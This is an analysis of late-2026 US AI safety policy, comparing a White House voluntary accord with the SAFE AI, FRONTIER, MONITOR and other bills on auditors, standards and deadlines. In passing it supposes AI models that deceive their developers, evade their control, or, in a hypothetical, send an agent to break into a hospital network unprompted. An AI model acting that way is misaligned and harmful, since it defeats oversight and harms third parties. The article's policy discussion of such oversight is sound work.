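On 29 September 2026, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump on "Super Intelligence", the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. It has four layers: model controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* uses the phrase "morally binding", so a company that violates the accord risks embarrassment but would not be fined.

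The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House published dates it had agreed with the companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

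The companies must therefore hire auditors a month before the deadline for the standards those auditors will presumably apply. The accord sets no deadline for finishing the audits. It also doesn't require auditors to be accredited, so a company could meet the hiring deadline by signing a contract on December 31 with a firm that has never tested an advanced model. Six companies hiring at once will also compete for the few experienced evaluators.

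Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a giant loophole in the deal and asks who audits the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit if accreditation became compulsory, but it is a good question, because Enron's auditor had plenty of credentials and was not strictly inspected.

As one possible answer, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a single body to handle accreditation and funding and to protect evaluators' independence. The federation argues that AI safety claims still rest entirely on companies' own tests and on vendors the companies select. This is accurate for the accord's audits but overstated in general, because British and American government testers also examine models.

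At the signing, the vice president spoke about working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* found start-up founders and venture capitalists in San Francisco delighted with the voluntary approach. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms less kindly as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

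An accord can start much sooner than a law, and this one covers Meta and SpaceX, which have been less open to outside evaluators than Anthropic. But it covers only the six companies that chose to sign, and Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop models, aren't among them. The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Without legal force, the audits depend on the companies' goodwill, as the embedded assessments at Anthropic and OpenAI do.

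### The task force behind the deadlines

The companies agreed on the dates with the administration's AI task force, which the government calls the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it with three vice chairs. The director of the White House science office also attended the meeting.

So far, the task force has mainly negotiated with developers and followed up on their promises. It doesn't audit models itself, and the accord gives it no power to impose penalties. But after the June restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI, developers would be unwise to treat its requests as optional.

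The task force could still ask for more without a new law. For example, it could ask the companies to publish their auditors' names, fees and access terms, which would show whether any company had hired a lenient auditor. Outsiders would currently have trouble telling a serious audit from a token one.

A second concern is how close the White House is to the government's technical experts. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, although CAISI is supposed to be an independent division. Informal reporting makes political pressure easier to apply and harder to trace, though it doesn't prove that anyone has changed a test result. Several of the bills would also give the Commerce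 Department much more power over AI.

### Government evaluators under the SAFE AI Act

Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, wrote the SAFE AI Act. They published an outline in November and then a discussion draft, which is text released for comment before a bill is formally introduced. Targeted News Service dates the draft to 2 December.

Under the draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. The models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three main bills.

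CAISI could also limit how quickly a company's models gain new abilities, or how much the company puts into developing them. It could require a certain level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Outsiders would struggle to check such limits because the relevant records are on the company's own systems, but evaluators already working inside the company would have a much better chance.

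The sponsors emphasise different parts of the bill in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Jacobs argues that "No industry gets to police itself" and points to civil penalties and emergency powers. Maloy wants companies to show "they've done their homework" and wants states such as Utah to be able to set their own safeguards. Beyer stresses that the sponsors are still asking experts and congressional committees for comments, so the details may change.

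The arrangement resembles METR's at Anthropic, except that the company couldn't choose or dismiss its evaluators. The same is true under California's AB 1. Evaluators who spent years in the same offices could still grow too close to the company, so the government would need to rotate them.

Finding the staff is a bigger difficulty. Ten evaluators in each of six companies would be 60 people, who at an assumed $250,000 each would cost $15 million a year. That is one and a half times what CAISI was due to receive in 2026 for everything it does. The sum is small for the federal government, but Congress has to provide it. A separate bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would establish CAISI in law and authorise funding for it. A House committee approved it in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

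Hashim and colleagues' main criticism of the SAFE AI Act is that it would start too slowly. The commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most other measures would wait 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in July 2027, they would begin in January 2029. If six developers each released two major models a year, 18 would come out during that delay. Some delay is hard to avoid, because CAISI would have to write standards and recruit people. But evaluators can start examining models before the standards are finished, so Congress could give them access earlier and leave the pass marks until later.

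### Licensed private auditors under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill, H.R. 9925, which Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July 2026. Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte as a formal co-sponsor, though the two are still talking. Hashim and colleagues report that the revised bill still relies on IVOs, has no binding federal safety standards, and would let the government block dangerous models.

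The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would have 180 days to write the rules for IVOs. An organisation applying for a licence as an IVO would submit a plan with its proposed tests, its staff's qualifications, and its method for getting a developer to fix problems. To grant a licence, the under secretary would have to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan was adequate. Panels of experts on particular catastrophic risks would give advice.

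This is close to the regulatory markets that Hadfield and Clark proposed. An IVO could lose its licence for misleading the government, departing from its plan, losing its independence or falling behind the technology.

An IVO could also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer then failed to make. This gives auditors a good reason to report problems, but an IVO might protect itself by listing every weakness it could think of, leaving officials to work out which ones mattered.

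The July text sets a goal of "acceptable" protection against catastrophic risk, which a model meets if its expected benefits outweigh that risk. A model likely to help cure diseases could therefore be more dangerous than a video generator and still pass. Weighing benefits against risk may make sense for society as a whole, but it is a strange task for an auditor. Experts in biological weapons have no special skill at forecasting a model's economic benefits. The developer knows the most about those benefits but also has the strongest reason to exaggerate them.

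The July text has two tiers of audit, depending on the developer's size over the previous three years:

| | Large developer | Very large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Over $50 million | Over $5 billion |
| Spending on AI development | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Outside checks | Yearly audit of whether it follows its own risk plan | The same audit, plus an assessment by a licensed IVO |

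Both groups must also have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The yearly audit works much as it does in Illinois, with the developer writing the plan and hiring the auditor.

A company has to meet both money tests to qualify. A laboratory that spent $20 billion on training but hadn't yet earned $50 million would face neither kind of audit, however dangerous its model was. AB 1 would avoid this because its test is based only on spending.

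The thresholds could also become outdated, because the under secretary could raise them but not lower them. Suppose a model with a dangerous ability takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train. If better methods halve that number, the next model with the same ability would take 10²⁶ and no longer be over the limit. The under secretary should also be able to lower the thresholds.

### Approval before release under the MONITOR Act

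Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act in the same week as the SAFE AI Act draft. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. IVOs would evaluate the models, and a new regulator in the Commerce Department would run the system.

In September, Schiff had praised the idea of "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies and argued that the law should require them everywhere (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). Schiff compared the situation with social media, where Congress left companies to regulate themselves.

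Compulsory approval addresses a weakness of private auditing, which is that a developer can ignore an auditor's findings, but it also makes a favourable report much more valuable. A month's delay could cost a developer more than the whole audit, so developers would favour a verifier that worked quickly and rarely objected. An agency that both licensed verifiers and approved models would need to repeat some of the verifiers' tests. Otherwise it could sign off on reports it didn't understand, much as the aviation regulator did with Boeing's assessments of the 737 MAX.

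MONITOR also makes the government's decision more visible. FRONTIER would let officials leave a model alone without formally endorsing it, but under MONITOR they would have approved every model on the market, so a disaster would embarrass them as well as the developer. This could make them more careful or reluctant to admit a mistake.

### Other proposals

FRONTIER grew out of the Great American AI Act, a much broader draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes a 269-page bill with twice-yearly audits of the leading developers and a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development. Brundage and colleagues suggest the same twice-yearly schedule for governance reviews, but a model released the day after an audit could be in use for almost six months before the next one.

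A separate bill would have created an AI Safety Board with 45 days' access to a model before release, compared with the 30 days in the June executive order. Opponents blocked the bill in September.

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would instead have the Department of Energy run a testing programme. Nextgov/FCW's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) explains that a developer couldn't put an advanced system on the market until it met the bill's safety criteria. The programme would use outside evaluators and include attempts to find a model's vulnerabilities. Legisletter's *S. 2938* (2025) adds that the department would have 90 days to set up the programme, and that violators would face fines of at least $1 million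 a day.

The Energy Department runs the national laboratories that work on nuclear weapons, so it already has secure computers and scientists with security clearances. This makes it well suited to weapons-related tests of AI models, but its expertise in judging whether a model deceives its developer is less obvious. In September 2026, Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on AI legislation, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

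Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine developers and their models. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

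Evaluators who found such a danger would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. An evaluator who noticed a serious problem in the first week of a six-week audit could wait more than a month to report it without breaking that rule. Registration is also weaker than licensing unless the department can refuse or remove a bad evaluator.

Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft is much weaker than FRONTIER and might make it legally harder than it is today to stop a dangerous release. Anthropic defends the draft as a set of "sensible policies" it has advocated since June. Anthropic lost access to two of its own products because of export controls, so it understandably wants clear limits on the government. But "imminent" is a demanding standard for a new model, because evaluators can often show that a model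 has a dangerous ability but not that somebody is about to use it.

Some bills focus on emergency powers rather than auditing. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a proposal by Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, to let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, allow the government to block unsafe models, and override state laws. Such powers are useful only if officials learn about the danger in time, which depends on who is looking for it.

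### The main proposals compared

In the FRONTIER row, the licensing and timing details come from the July text, while the entries on the power to block models and the lack of binding safety standards describe Trahan's revision.

| Proposal | Who sets standards | Who audits, and who picks or pays them | Who oversees the auditors | Who can block a model | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The companies | Outside auditors hired by the companies | Nobody | Nobody, under the accord itself | Auditors hired by 31 December 2026 |
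| SAFE AI Act | The government | Government staff inside the companies | The government, as their employer | Commerce secretary | Emergency orders almost at once; most duties after 18 months |
| MONITOR Act | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Private IVOs | The same regulator | The regulator, by refusing approval | Approval before each release |
| FRONTIER Act | Minimum contents for risk plans, but no binding safety standards | Licensed IVOs for very large developers; auditors hired by developers for yearly compliance checks | Commerce Department licenses IVOs | The government | Licensing rules within 180 days; risk plans and first compliance audits after a year |
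| Anthropic's draft | The bill lists the dangers that count | Private evaluators, whom developers may pay | Commerce Department registers them | The government, for a few imminent dangers | Periodic evaluations; urgent findings within 72 hours |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Energy Department, within the bill's criteria | Energy Department, with outside evaluators | Energy Department | The government, until a model meets the criteria | Programme set up within 90 days |

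Unlike the bills, the accord has no public overseer. The largest practical difference among the bills is whether officials see the evidence themselves or rely on someone else's report.

### One model under two bills

Suppose both SAFE and FRONTIER were fully in force, with FRONTIER's details as in the July text. A developer with $8 billion in revenue and $15 billion in AI spending over three years finishes training a new model, using 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The model is good at helping beginners grow dangerous viruses, and its safeguards stop most, but not all, requests for such help.

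Under SAFE, government evaluators test the model before the developer's staff start using it. They have biologists question it and find that a patient attacker can get past the safeguards. The developer improves its filters, and the evaluators test the model again before release. If it still does not meet the government's standards, the commerce secretary can block its release. If the model is released and one of its agents later breaks into a hospital's network without being told to, the developer is liable for the damage.

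Under FRONTIER, the developer has a public plan stating which abilities it considers dangerous. The developer tests the model against its own thresholds and decides whether to use the model internally. The plan must explain how a third party checks the risk and the safeguards, but the developer fills in the details. A licensed IVO then assesses the plan, the developer's management and how the developer handles the risks it has found.

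Whether the IVO would find the flaw depends on the methods in its licence. An IVO that runs its own biological tests might do as well as the government's team. One that only reviews the developer's results would find the flaw only if the developer's testers had been thorough. If the IVO does find it, it recommends stronger filters. The developer can refuse, but the government would then learn of the flaw from the IVO's report and could block the model.

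Evaluators under SAFE would probably catch this problem earlier, because they test before internal use and don't depend on the developer's thresholds. FRONTIER would have an advantage if the government's team had chosen a poor test, since a competing IVO might have a better one. Congress could combine the two, with government staff testing for the worst dangers and licensed firms checking the rest of the company's work.

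The difference is greater for a smaller developer. If the same model came from a company with $2 billion in revenue over three years, the company would face a yearly audit of its own plan under the July text of FRONTIER but no assessment by an IVO, although the virus would be just as dangerous.

### Supporters and opponents

At a meeting with lawmakers on 15 September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, endorsed FRONTIER's requirement for independent audits of the largest developers. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that this was the first time the company had backed a federal mandate of this kind. Lehane was talking about the original bill, so OpenAI hasn't necessarily accepted Trahan's revision, which would leave stronger state laws in place.

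OpenAI had also proposed audits in its own federal blueprint. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that the blueprint's most important requirements, including third-party audits, rely on methods that don't exist yet. The same objection applies to every bill here. FRONTIER addresses it by letting IVOs propose and improve methods, and SAFE by giving officials time to write standards, but neither guarantees that good methods will be ready.

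FRONTIER's supporters most like its flexibility. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation think tank, called it the most promising proposal to date because it avoids writing detailed technical standards into law. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, praised the competition between verifiers and the government's power to revoke licences. In a statement on Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that studies AI auditing, welcomed the "strong auditing provisions" but wanted further improvements. Fathom and AVERI both exist to promote this kind of auditing, so their approval is unsurprising.

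The plans to override state laws drew more opposition than the audits did. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged the Great American AI Act the best federal framework on advanced AI safety up to then, but harmful overall because it would override so many state laws. Labour unions and consumer advocates also opposed it. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), raised a similar objection to the original FRONTIER Act. ARI also complained that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations, which matters for audits because employees often know what an auditor should look at.

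None of the three main bills now overrides stronger state laws, so Illinois could keep its annual audit. Companies that wanted a single national rule therefore have less reason to support the bills.

On 16 September, ARI (2026) and a coalition that included Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and the Institute for Family Studies wrote to Senate leaders. They asked for binding safety standards set by the government, audits that are "both mandatory and conducted independently", and examination of models before internal use as well as before release. SAFE fits these requests best. FRONTIER lacks binding safety standards, and the White House accord meets almost none of the requests. The signatories didn't specify whether public or private auditors should do the work, which may have helped such different groups agree.

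Choosing private auditors could become a political fight. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some evaluators have come under attack for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money and time and has funded a lot of AI safety work. An official who licenses auditors could reject capable ones or approve weak ones because of their politics. Published criteria and written reasons would make this harder. The findings required by FRONTIER's July text would provide some of this protection.

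None of the bills is close to becoming law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House committees had approved 11 AI bills by mid-September, but none had reached the floor. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the original FRONTIER as still in committee. Bills that haven't passed expire when a new Congress begins in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

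Democrats will then control Congress, which should help Schiff, Trahan and the two Democrats behind SAFE. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the committee that handles much technology legislation, has already published six principles for governing AI (Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026)). But Trump can veto a bill, and the administration has said it would rather work with the companies than regulate them. SAFE has one Republican sponsor, and the revised FRONTIER has lost its best-known one. Unless the bills gain more Republican support, the auditors hired under the accord will probably start work before Congress decides who should audit the companies.
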